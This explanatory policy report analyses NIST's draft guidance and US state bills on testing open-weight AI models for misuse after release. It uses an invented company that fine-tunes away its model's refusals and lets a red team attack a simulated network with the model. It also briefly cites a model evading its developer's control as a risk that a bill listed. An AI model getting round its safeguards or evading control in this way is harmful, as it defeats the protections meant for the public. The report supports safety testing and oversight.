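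Filtering training data protects better than refusals against someone who only wants to extract what a model already knows, because the model knows less. But the model may still infer some of the removed material from related biology, and filtering can make it less useful to legitimate researchers. Fine-tuning on the removed data can also restore the knowledge. The Singapore Consensus noted that training meant to resist fine-tuning does not currently resist it for long. A developer could test both filtering and this kind of training by giving a red team the model's weights, the removed data and a fixed amount of computing power.

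Appendix B also recommends considering a staged release, in which the company first offers the model through a programming interface and publishes the weights later. NIST reasons that the company can learn from the hosted stage while it can still withdraw the model. The company would see how people misuse the model with clever prompts and how they connect it to their own tools, but it would learn little about retraining unless it also let some customers fine-tune the model. NIST warns that a fine-tuning service can weaken safeguards, but the company can shut the service down if something goes wrong.

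For a model good at finding software flaws, NIST suggests giving verified organizations access first, so they can fix some flaws before attackers can use the model. It also cautions that defenders take time to adopt new tools, many organizations install security updates slowly, and many old systems can no longer receive them. A few weeks of early access may therefore achieve little.

### Practice 5.3: the margin of safety

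If the risk is still too high after a developer has tested its model and added safeguards, NIST recommends in Practice 5.3 that the developer consider a more limited release, further safeguards or more time for testing. NIST also suggests a margin of safety between the risk the developer estimates before release and the risk it expects in the real world. The margin can allow for what attackers may later learn about misusing or augmenting the model and getting around its safeguards. It should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain.

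A calculation in Appendix E helps show how large the margin might need to be. NIST calculates that if a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, each attack takes only 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 25% more of them. The added risk is 0.25 times the existing risk. In general, if the automated share of the work is *s*, the added risk is *s* / (1 − *s*) times the existing risk.

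Suppose a developer measures an automated share of 20%, and a year after release somebody writes an agent program that raises it to 50%. An attacker can now carry out twice as many attacks as without the model, so the added risk equals the existing risk. The added risk has grown fourfold, although the automated share has grown only two and a half times. A margin that looks generous in test scores may therefore be too small to limit the harm. The calculation is only a rough guide because, as NIST points out, each further target may be harder to attack, or cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.

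### A hypothetical open release

Tidewater, an invented company, wants to publish the weights of a language model with 70 billion parameters. All the figures below are also invented, and the example covers only the risk of cyberattacks.

Before training, Tidewater chooses a proxy model, which is an already deployed model of similar capability (Practice 1.1). It picks an open-weight model that another firm published a year earlier and tests it on 40 hacking tasks. With an agent program from the time of its release, the original model solves 9. The best fine-tuned version published since then, run with the best newer agent program, solves 14. This gives Tidewater one example of how much a year of public modification can add to a model's capability. It records the comparison and how it expects its own model to differ from the proxy.

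The company then describes a likely attacker, a small criminal group that wants to hold firms' data for ransom (Practice 1.2). It lists the steps of such an attack, notes where a model could help, and estimates how likely and how harmful the attack would be compared with what the group can do using existing tools (Practice 1.3). For the second objective, the company writes down in advance that it will not publish the weights if it expects people to get the model to solve more than 25 of the 40 tasks within a year of release. It also records why it thinks success on these tasks indicates a real danger.

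While training the model, Tidewater limits which employees can access the weights and requires two people to approve any copy (Practice 3.2). It then prepares 20 separate practice tasks, uses them to improve its prompts and agent program, and tests four versions of the finished model on the original 40 tasks (Practice 4.1).

| Version of Tidewater's model | Tasks solved out of 40 |
|---|---|
| As intended for release, with a basic agent program | 6 |
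| Refusals trained away, same agent program | 11 |
| Refusals trained away, with a debugger, a decompiler and a browser | 17 |
| Same tools, after fine-tuning on solutions to old hacking competitions | 21 |

If Tidewater had tested only the version it meant to publish, it would have reported a score of 6. The company checks that none of the competition solutions gives away the answer to any of the 40 tasks. It records the training data, the amount of training, the tools and the cost of each run.

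Next, an outside red team tries to break into a simulated office network with the model's help (Practice 4.2). With access only to the hosted model, the team fails after two weeks. With the weights, it succeeds in four days, including one day spent removing the model's refusals. Tidewater records the team's expertise, time, access and results. The team needed the weights to succeed, and Tidewater wants to publish them.

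Tidewater now has to choose a margin of safety (Practice 5.3). The older model gained 5 tasks in a year. Some of that gain came from better tools and fine-tuning, which Tidewater has already applied to its own model, so adding all 5 may be too cautious. It adds them anyway because it is unsure, which brings the total to 26, one above its limit. It decides to host the model for now and give security firms early access, allowing a few of them to fine-tune it. It records its reasons.

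Another company with the same results might argue that its testers had already found most of the likely improvements. It could add 2 instead of 5, get 23, and publish the weights the same day. It would have followed Practice 5.3 as well as Tidewater did, as long as it had considered later modification and written down its reasons.

Suppose Tidewater publishes a later version that stays under the limit. The company can no longer see how most people use the model, so it sets up a way for people to report misuse. It also asks hosting platforms to act on modified versions made for harmful purposes, as NIST recommends in Appendix B for models with available weights. Staff follow security forums and news reports. Since the company cannot recall the model, it plans to use what it learns in decisions about the next one (Practice 6.2). Its public report describes the tests, the safeguards, and the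 steps that downstream developers should take (Practice 7.1). The report leaves out the exact recipe for the version that scored 21, because NIST asks developers to withhold details that would endanger the public.

### What the developer has to decide alone

Tidewater itself had to choose the modifications, the amount of fine-tuning and the size of the margin. NIST gives many examples of tools and ways to improve a model, but no minimum set that every developer should test. It does not mention merging or quantization, which people who modify open models commonly use. A developer could test an agent program and one fine-tuned version and reasonably believe it had done enough.

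NIST also sets no budget for fine-tuning. Tidewater's score of 21 depended on how much training it paid for and which data it used. Ten times as much training might have taken the model past the limit even before the company added any margin. NIST asks developers to compare their effort with an attacker's, but leaves them to choose the attacker and estimate what that attacker could spend.

NIST does not specify the size of the margin or a date for retesting a published model. It recommends updating risk assessments as new evidence appears, and updating public reports regularly, for example with each major new version. Neither recommendation would clearly require Tidewater to repeat its 40 tasks when someone releases a much better agent program.

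Some of this vagueness is reasonable. NIST describes the methods for measuring misuse risk as immature, and it wants developers to choose practices in proportion to the risk. A fixed list of modifications would soon be out of date, and a testing budget that a large company could easily afford could stop a university from publishing anything. But the vagueness also means that outsiders learn little about the risk from a developer's claim to have followed the guidance. They would need to see which versions the developer tested, how much it spent on them and what margin it used. The records NIST lists would cover most of this if developers published them, but NIST allows developers to keep sensitive details private.

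### What changed from the first draft

The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) came out in the same month as NTIA's report. It had less detail on how to test a model but was more direct about open weights in some places.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Assess what an attacker could do with the weights and other tools | Maximize the score through prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other means |
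| Red-teaming without safeguards before release | Not mentioned | Suggested |
| How long red-team results apply | State the period | Consider what may become public, with no stated period |
| Acceptable risk | A threshold for each threat profile | The organization's risk tolerance |
| Margin of safety | Between estimated risk and risk tolerance | Between estimated risk and expected real-world risk |
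| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the deployment | Modify or delay the deployment |
| Publishing weights | Consider when it is appropriate | Consider hosting the model first |

NIST's changes to its testing guidance are mostly improvements. The 2024 draft asked developers to test systems "reasonably optimized" for the task but didn't name fine-tuning as a way to optimize them. The 2025 draft names fine-tuning and adds testing without safeguards, so developers who follow it are more likely to find out what a modified version can do. But it no longer tells developers to assume, when they test capabilities, that an attacker has the weights. That assumption now appears only in the red-teaming practice, as one of several levels of access to consider.

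Dropping the time period was a loss. Under the first draft, Tidewater would have had to state how long its red-team results applied, such as twelve months, and consider everything that might become public in that time. Neither draft set a date for retesting, but a stated period would at least have shown users when the results were out of date.

The old margin of safety also gave a clearer rule for decisions. A developer would set a limit for each kind of attacker and stay below it by a chosen amount. Under the new definition, the developer estimates how much worse the real risk may be than the measured one, then judges separately whether it can accept the result. Although a careful developer could make the same decision under either definition, a less careful one could now more easily avoid setting a limit, because NIST no longer asks for a threshold for each threat profile.

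In the first draft, NIST also warned that publishing weights can greatly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse, and gave this as an example of how the choice of release affects risk. The matching recommendation in the second draft is only to consider whether a release would change how many people have access and how much access they get. The most explicit warning about published weights is now in Appendix B, beside the advice on staged release.

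NIST made these revisions after more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its announcement of the second draft, NIST said it wanted developers of open models to find the guidance useful and apply it proportionately. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The advice to host a model before publishing its weights is probably the most useful addition for open-model developers, because hosting lets them gather evidence about misuse while they can still withhold the weights.

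## What force do the two federal documents have?

Neither document has ever bound a developer. NTIA wrote its report to advise President Biden, and NIST wrote AI 800-1 as a set of voluntary practices that it does not appear to have finalized. A company could publish a model's weights without testing any modified versions and face no penalty under either document. The executive order that led to both documents has been revoked, and federal policy has since moved toward encouraging open models. Much of their remaining influence may come through state law.

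### A revoked order and an unfinished draft

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1. Three days later he signed a new order directing agencies to put innovation and competitiveness first and reduce regulatory burdens, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026).

The revocation did not withdraw either document. But the President who had asked for NTIA's advice was out of office, and NIST was no longer under the order's instructions to finish its guidance. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also lost its legal effect, though both documents still use it.

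NIST updated its announcement of the draft on February 4 and kept the comment period open until March 15, 2025. As of December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of technology rules, listed no step after the consultation closed. In March 2026, NIST's own page still offered only the second draft. NIST therefore seems to have left AI 800-1 as a draft, without adopting, replacing or withdrawing it.

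The NIST text is still a draft, so a developer that relies on it is relying on a proposal that could change. NIST redefined the margin of safety between the first draft and the second, and could do so again in a final version.

### What CAISI took over

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the AI Safety Institute, which wrote AI 800-1, into CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The new center stayed inside NIST, which described it in a summary for its advisory committee as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025).

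Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also asked it to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems and to oppose burdensome regulation abroad. His three examples match the subjects of AI 800-1's two most detailed appendices, so the draft's main concerns remained part of the center's work after the name change. His examples did not include sexual images of children, which AI 800-1 also covers.

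The word "demonstrable" fits the risk from later modification less well. A developer can demonstrate what its model does today, but can only forecast the risk from a version that somebody may build next year. AI 800-1 recommends a margin of safety, which requires such a forecast. CAISI could still treat the risk as demonstrable if its testers fine-tuned the model and measured the result.

CAISI also inherited the TRAINS Taskforce, which includes experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health who test models for national-security risks. The taskforce was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The government therefore has more people who could test modified models than it had when NTIA complained about its lack of capacity, but developers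 have no duty to wait for those tests.

### NIST's newer work on evaluation

CAISI published a draft of a second guidance document, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. It covers automated benchmarks, in which a program gives a model a set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary and apply to AI agents as well as language models.

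AI 800-2 is therefore relevant to tools. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, refers evaluators to AI 800-2 for questions about testing agents, including how to design the scaffolding and set up the sandbox (the isolated computer environment in which an agent works).

NIST's announcement does not mention fine-tuning or open weights. A tester could run any of the benchmarks on a fine-tuned model, but the advice to make one is in AI 800-1. NIST also acknowledges in the announcement that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and CAISI expects to write more voluntary guidelines for other kinds of tests.

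Two other NIST projects concern measurement in general. AI 800-3, which NIST introduced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, covers the statistics of benchmark results. In July 2026 NIST opened a voluntary programme that tests models on data they have not seen before. It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, Defense One (2026) reported. Better statistics and new test data would make any model's score more trustworthy, including a modified model's, but they don't determine which modified versions a developer should test.

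### Open models in federal policy since 2025

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy. The plan leaves the choice between an open and a closed release to the developer and calls for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It describes open models as valuable because startups can use them without depending on one supplier, and because American models might become the standard abroad. It gives CAISI the lead in working with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks, and also calls for evaluations of adversaries' systems. It does not make any of this testing a condition of publishing weights.

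The plan also gave NTIA the new task of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. A year earlier, the agency had proposed a programme to monitor those models for danger, but no agency appears to have set it up. CAISI does some of that work when it compares open models with closed ones, but nobody has attached a policy response to the results.

The federal government came closer to testing models before release in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The three agencies would also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's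 *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Companies could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement.

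Officials then reportedly exempted open-weight models from the tests. At a closed meeting on August 4, they told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption also covers American open models. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how it defines open-weight models or why it exempts them.

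The exemption probably changes little for Chinese companies. They had no obligation to take part, and American agencies can download their models once the weights are public. It matters more for American developers of open models. The framework offers thirty days of government testing only to companies that can withdraw a model after release, although the testing would be most useful to those that cannot. An American developer can still ask CAISI for a voluntary test.

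The administration argues that compulsory testing rules would go out of date too fast. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished it, and that he wanted to support American open-source AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Cairncross's objection is a good one against a fixed list of tests, but it is weaker against a general duty to test the strongest version a developer can build, because that version would change as methods improved.

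### Attempts to override state laws

Without a binding federal rule, state laws became more important, and the administration has tried to displace them. Federal law can override, or "pre-empt", conflicting state law, but a president cannot do this by order because only Congress can legislate, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025) points out. Trump therefore acted indirectly through Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the Justice Department to sue states, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them, and other agencies to look for federal rules that might take precedence.

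Congress has been reluctant to pre-empt state AI laws. Senators rejected an earlier, broad proposal to do so by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The table shows the position as of December 1, 2026.

| Attempt | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | Challenge state AI laws in court | Running since January 2026; no ruling that overrides a state AI law |
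| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | Persuade Congress to pre-empt burdensome state laws | No statute |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Stop states from regulating how developers build AI for three years | Not enacted |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement, July 2026 | Declare that federal law pre-empts some state AI laws | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bar new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Under revision |

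In the main court case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over its ban on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined in, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The case therefore gives little indication of how a court would treat a state law on catastrophic risk, which is a different kind of law.

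The Federal Trade Commission's argument also applies poorly to state frontier laws. Trump asked the commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make developers alter a model's truthful outputs, but a duty to publish test results does not alter what the model writes. In a more relevant part of the order, Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. State frontier laws depend heavily on disclosure, so a company might challenge them on First Amendment grounds.

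The FRONTIER Act could affect modification more directly. As introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, it might have stopped states from introducing a requirement that developers report how they tested fine-tuned versions, since this would arguably count as a risk-transparency duty. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, but that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the chances of her version, although Trump could veto it.

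Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would also have strengthened CAISI by establishing it in law and giving it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At present, a commerce secretary can change CAISI's remit with a press statement, as Lutnick did.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's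 *US AI accord*.

None of the four commitments mentions released weights, fine-tuning or modified versions. The closest is the first, in which the companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). For an open-weight model, a company can keep only the training part of that promise. This gap directly affects some signatories, including Meta and OpenAI.

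An auditor could still ask before a release whether the company had tested a version without refusals, but the accord leaves that to the auditor and the company. The signatories agreed to meet and develop best practices, and they accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense later. They could take up AI 800-1's advice on fine-tuning at those meetings, but they have not promised to.

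### How a voluntary text can acquire force

State law can give the federal guidance indirect influence. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. Developers must explain this even though the federal government does not require them to follow any particular standard.

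A large developer that writes a NIST suggestion into its own framework makes it a commitment that California can enforce, because state law penalizes large developers that do not comply with their frameworks. Suppose such a developer writes that it follows Practice 4.1 of AI 800-1 and fine-tunes every open-weight model for the highest score before release, but later publishes a model after testing only the original version. California could penalize the developer, but NIST could do nothing.

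This works only if the company chooses to make the commitment. It could reasonably argue that an unfinished draft is not a national standard. It could instead cite AI 800-2 and describe careful benchmark tests of the unmodified model. Or it could write that it "considers" NIST guidance, a promise that would be hard to enforce because almost any internal discussion would satisfy it. A final version of AI 800-1 would make the first argument much harder to defend, and a clear minimum set of modifications to test would make vague promises easier to spot.

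## Which state bills would have required tests for later modification?

Two state bills would have made developers test for later modification, but neither requirement is law. California legislators passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a similar requirement in June 2025, then dropped the requirement in 2026. Both bills covered open-weight models through general duties to consider what other people might do with a model after its release, not through separate rules.

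### What SB 1047 covered

Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California State Legislature, 2024) applied to "covered models", which it defined as models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Many open models are far smaller. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. Even at $10 an hour, that would have cost $21 million, so the bill would not have covered the model, however easily someone could modify it.

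The bill also reached "covered model derivatives", of which there were four kinds:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone changed after training by means other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy that someone combined with other software

SB 1047 counted adding tools as modifying a model, a point Executive Order 14110 had left unclear. The bill's definition of "post-training modification" covered any way of changing a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning it, giving it access to tools or data, and removing its safeguards.

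Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties as the original company.

### An example on each side of the line

Suppose Tidewater, the invented company from the NIST example, later publishes the weights of a much larger model. Training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and cost $150 million, or $7.5 million per 10²⁵ operations. Other people then modify the model and pay the same rate for computing.

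| Modification | Operations | Cost | Status under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very heavy fine-tuning on chemistry data | 4 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | New covered model; the fine-tuner is its developer |
| Heavy fine-tuning on computer code | 2 × 10²⁵ | $15 million | Derivative of Tidewater's model |
| Fine-tuning to remove refusals | 10²² | $7,500 | Neither, on a literal reading |
| Connection to a terminal and browser | None | No training cost | Derivative of Tidewater's model |

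The exclusion of the $7,500 version looks like a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excluded the cheap versions people are most likely to make. A draft from June 2024 had no cost test for fine-tuning, so every fine-tuned copy below the computing limit was a derivative. Legislators probably added the $10 million figure to keep small firms from being classed as developers of covered models, then repeated it in the definition of derivatives, where it had the opposite of the effect they wanted.

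Cheaper computing would have widened the gap. If the price had fallen by two thirds, fine-tuning with 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost $8.75 million. The resulting model would have used too much computing to count as a derivative but cost too little to count as a new covered model. A state agency could have changed the computing limits from 2027, but only legislators could have changed the cost test, apart from adjustments for inflation.

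A court might have closed the gap, because legislators wanted the act "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". Tidewater would also have had to consider the $7,500 version in its tests, because the definition of "post-training modification" had no minimum cost.

### The duty to test

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other harms of similar severity. The protocol would have had to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks from post-training modifications, and address whether someone could use the model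 to modify models or create another covered model in a dangerous way.

The developer then had to follow the protocol and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm.

The developer would have had to reevaluate the model's capabilities and its own safeguards every year. If somebody had published a much better agent program, Tidewater would have had to take it into account at the next annual review. AI 800-1 has no comparable deadline.

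The bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care", but it did not specify an amount of fine-tuning. One factor in judging that care was how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, which would have been a weak standard if no company did much fine-tuning before release. Developers would also have had to consider applicable guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute. If Newsom had signed the bill, a developer could not have ignored AI 800-1's later advice to fine-tune a model for the highest score.

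### How the wording changed

An earlier version of SB 1047 had stricter testing requirements. Developers had to explain how their tests incorporated fine-tuning by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate" dangerous abilities, and had to allow a reasonable margin for safety. The June amendments, which appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), removed both requirements. The new wording required only that a developer's procedure assess the risks of modification. A developer could have argued that a written analysis was enough, without anyone trying to build a dangerous version of the model.

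The earlier bill exempted derivatives from most duties but did not specify that someone other than the original developer had to own them. A company could have copied its own model onto different computers and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee closed this loophole in the same amendments by applying the duties to both covered models and derivatives.

The committee also doubted that a developer could answer for all fine-tuning by other people below 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the point at which responsibility passed to the fine-tuner. That threshold was nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model, and much less fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. According to OpenAI's guidance, behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Leaked figures, which the committee treated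 with caution, put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as much.

This comparison shows how little money it takes to change a model, but not whether that amount is enough to make it dangerous. A lower limit would also have moved the testing duties onto smaller firms with less money for them. The committee kept the limit and let the state update it from 2027 as evidence accumulated.

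### Objections from industry

Open-source developers worried most about "full shutdown", the requirement that a developer be able to stop its models from running. The committee's analysis quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which wrote for a coalition of trade associations. The chamber argued that developers might be liable for downstream uses they could not control, and that this would make it harder to publish models openly. It wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable instead.

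The committee limited the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control and assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain a "kill switch". The final bill similarly limited cybersecurity and incident-reporting duties. It also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", and dropped the requirement that developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

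These changes addressed the shutdown problem but only part of the complaint about liability. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability as covering models that developers "directly control". The bill's text was broader, because the testing duty and the release ban applied to derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them. Tidewater would not have had to shut down a stranger's copy, but it would have had to judge before release whether such copies posed an unreasonable risk. The trade associations were right that this made publishing weights legally riskier than hosting a model.

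The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, objected that special treatment for derivatives favored the largest existing models and the products built on them over new competitors. The committee's amendments only partly addressed this objection by ending the exemption for original developers' copies of their own models. Firms that did modest fine-tuning on someone else's model were still exempt from all the testing duties that applied to firms training a covered model from scratch.

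Supporters replied that the bill would affect few companies. Encode Justice, one of its sponsors, pointed out that no model of the required size was public yet. The committee added that developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments, although those claims didn't establish whether they also tested versions that others might make.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) raised objections largely unrelated to these disputes. He objected to choosing models by their cost and computing power, arguing that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for imposing strict standards on large systems even for basic tasks, without considering whether the setting was high-risk.

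Governor Newsom did not mention fine-tuning, derivatives or open weights when he vetoed SB 1047, so the veto is poor evidence that he opposed testing for later modification. His point about smaller models is a reason to extend such testing to them. Someone could take an open model that cost $20 million to train, fine-tune it on laboratory data, and get the kind of small, specialized model he described, but SB 1047 would not have applied to either model.

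Newsom wanted rules based on evidence and cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national-security guidance as an example. Two months earlier, the institute had published the first draft of AI 800-1, which covered attackers with access to a model's weights. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

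### New York's testing clause

The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously on June 12, 2025, as IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it. The act applied to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Its main definition of a frontier model used the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million.

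Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer had to write and implement a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model. Publishing weights counted as deployment, because the definition included making a model available for modification or copying. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and whether any of these could increase that risk:

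- misuse of the model
- modification of the model
- running the model with more computing power
- the model evading its developer's or user's control
- combining the model with other software
- using the model to create another frontier model

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

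Computing power was a useful addition because a downloader can let a model reason for longer or try a task many times without changing its weights or adding tools. Longer reasoning alone greatly improved gpt-oss-120b's mathematics score. An early print on the New York State Senate website did not mention computing power. It also covered only changes that "would produce critical risk", while the version that passed covered changes that would increase the risk.

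The act did not define "modified." Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals would surely have counted, but developers would still have had to decide how much fine-tuning to try and whether to add new capabilities. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* reports a critic's warning that ambiguity could make compliance harder and invite arbitrary enforcement, and the testing clause was open to that criticism. Bores defended the act by arguing that major companies had already promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to have or follow such plans.

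### Harm by other people, and distilled models

New York legislators also limited when a developer would be responsible for harm caused by someone else. Suppose Tidewater publishes a model, and a criminal removes its refusals and uses it to help kill 100 people with a chemical weapon. The harm would be attributed to Tidewater only if the company's actions were a substantial factor, the criminal's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and Tidewater could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or other safety measures.

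This rule would have protected developers from liability for unlikely misuse, but their own test results could have weakened that protection. If Tidewater's testers had built a dangerous version in a day, the company would have struggled to argue that nobody could have foreseen someone else doing the same. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore have preferred to test less thoroughly, although the testing clause would have limited how much it could cut back.

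The RAISE Act had no equivalent of SB 1047's threshold for heavy fine-tuning. ASIS International, citing TechCrunch, reported that the bill would not hold companies accountable for critical harms merely for further training existing frontier models. The bill also did not require a kill switch. Both choices avoided complaints that SB 1047 had drawn.

The act did have a separate rule for distillation. It treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the original model met the main definition and someone spent more than $5 million on computing for the distillation. If Tidewater had spent $8 million distilling its $150 million model, it would have needed a safety protocol for the smaller model too, but not if it had spent $4 million.

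A startup that spent the same $8 million distilling Tidewater's model would also have created a frontier model. But it would have had no duties under the act, because it had not spent $100 million and so was not a large developer. The rule would have stopped only large developers from releasing smaller copies of their models without a protocol. When testing the original model, Tidewater would still have had to consider whether someone could use it to create another frontier model.

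### How New York dropped the clause

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates the act's enactment to December 19, 2025. On January 8, 2026, Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which replaced the act's entire main text. The new text, which will apply from January 1, 2027, drops the testing clause, the rule on distilled models, and the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It instead requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

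In the new bill's findings, legislators wrote that major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them gave the public consistent and sufficient information. This explains why they required disclosure, but not why they removed the testing clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the amendment as a move toward California's law, which by then was SB 53. Legislators probably dropped the clause because they replaced the whole text to match California's, rather than because they had decided that testing for modification was a bad idea.

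## What do the enacted state frontier laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on "frontier models", the models that take the most computing power to train. All three require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their assessments when they release a model. These duties apply to open-weight models too, because each law counts publishing weights as deployment. Developers decide which versions to test, and none of the laws requires them to test a modified version.

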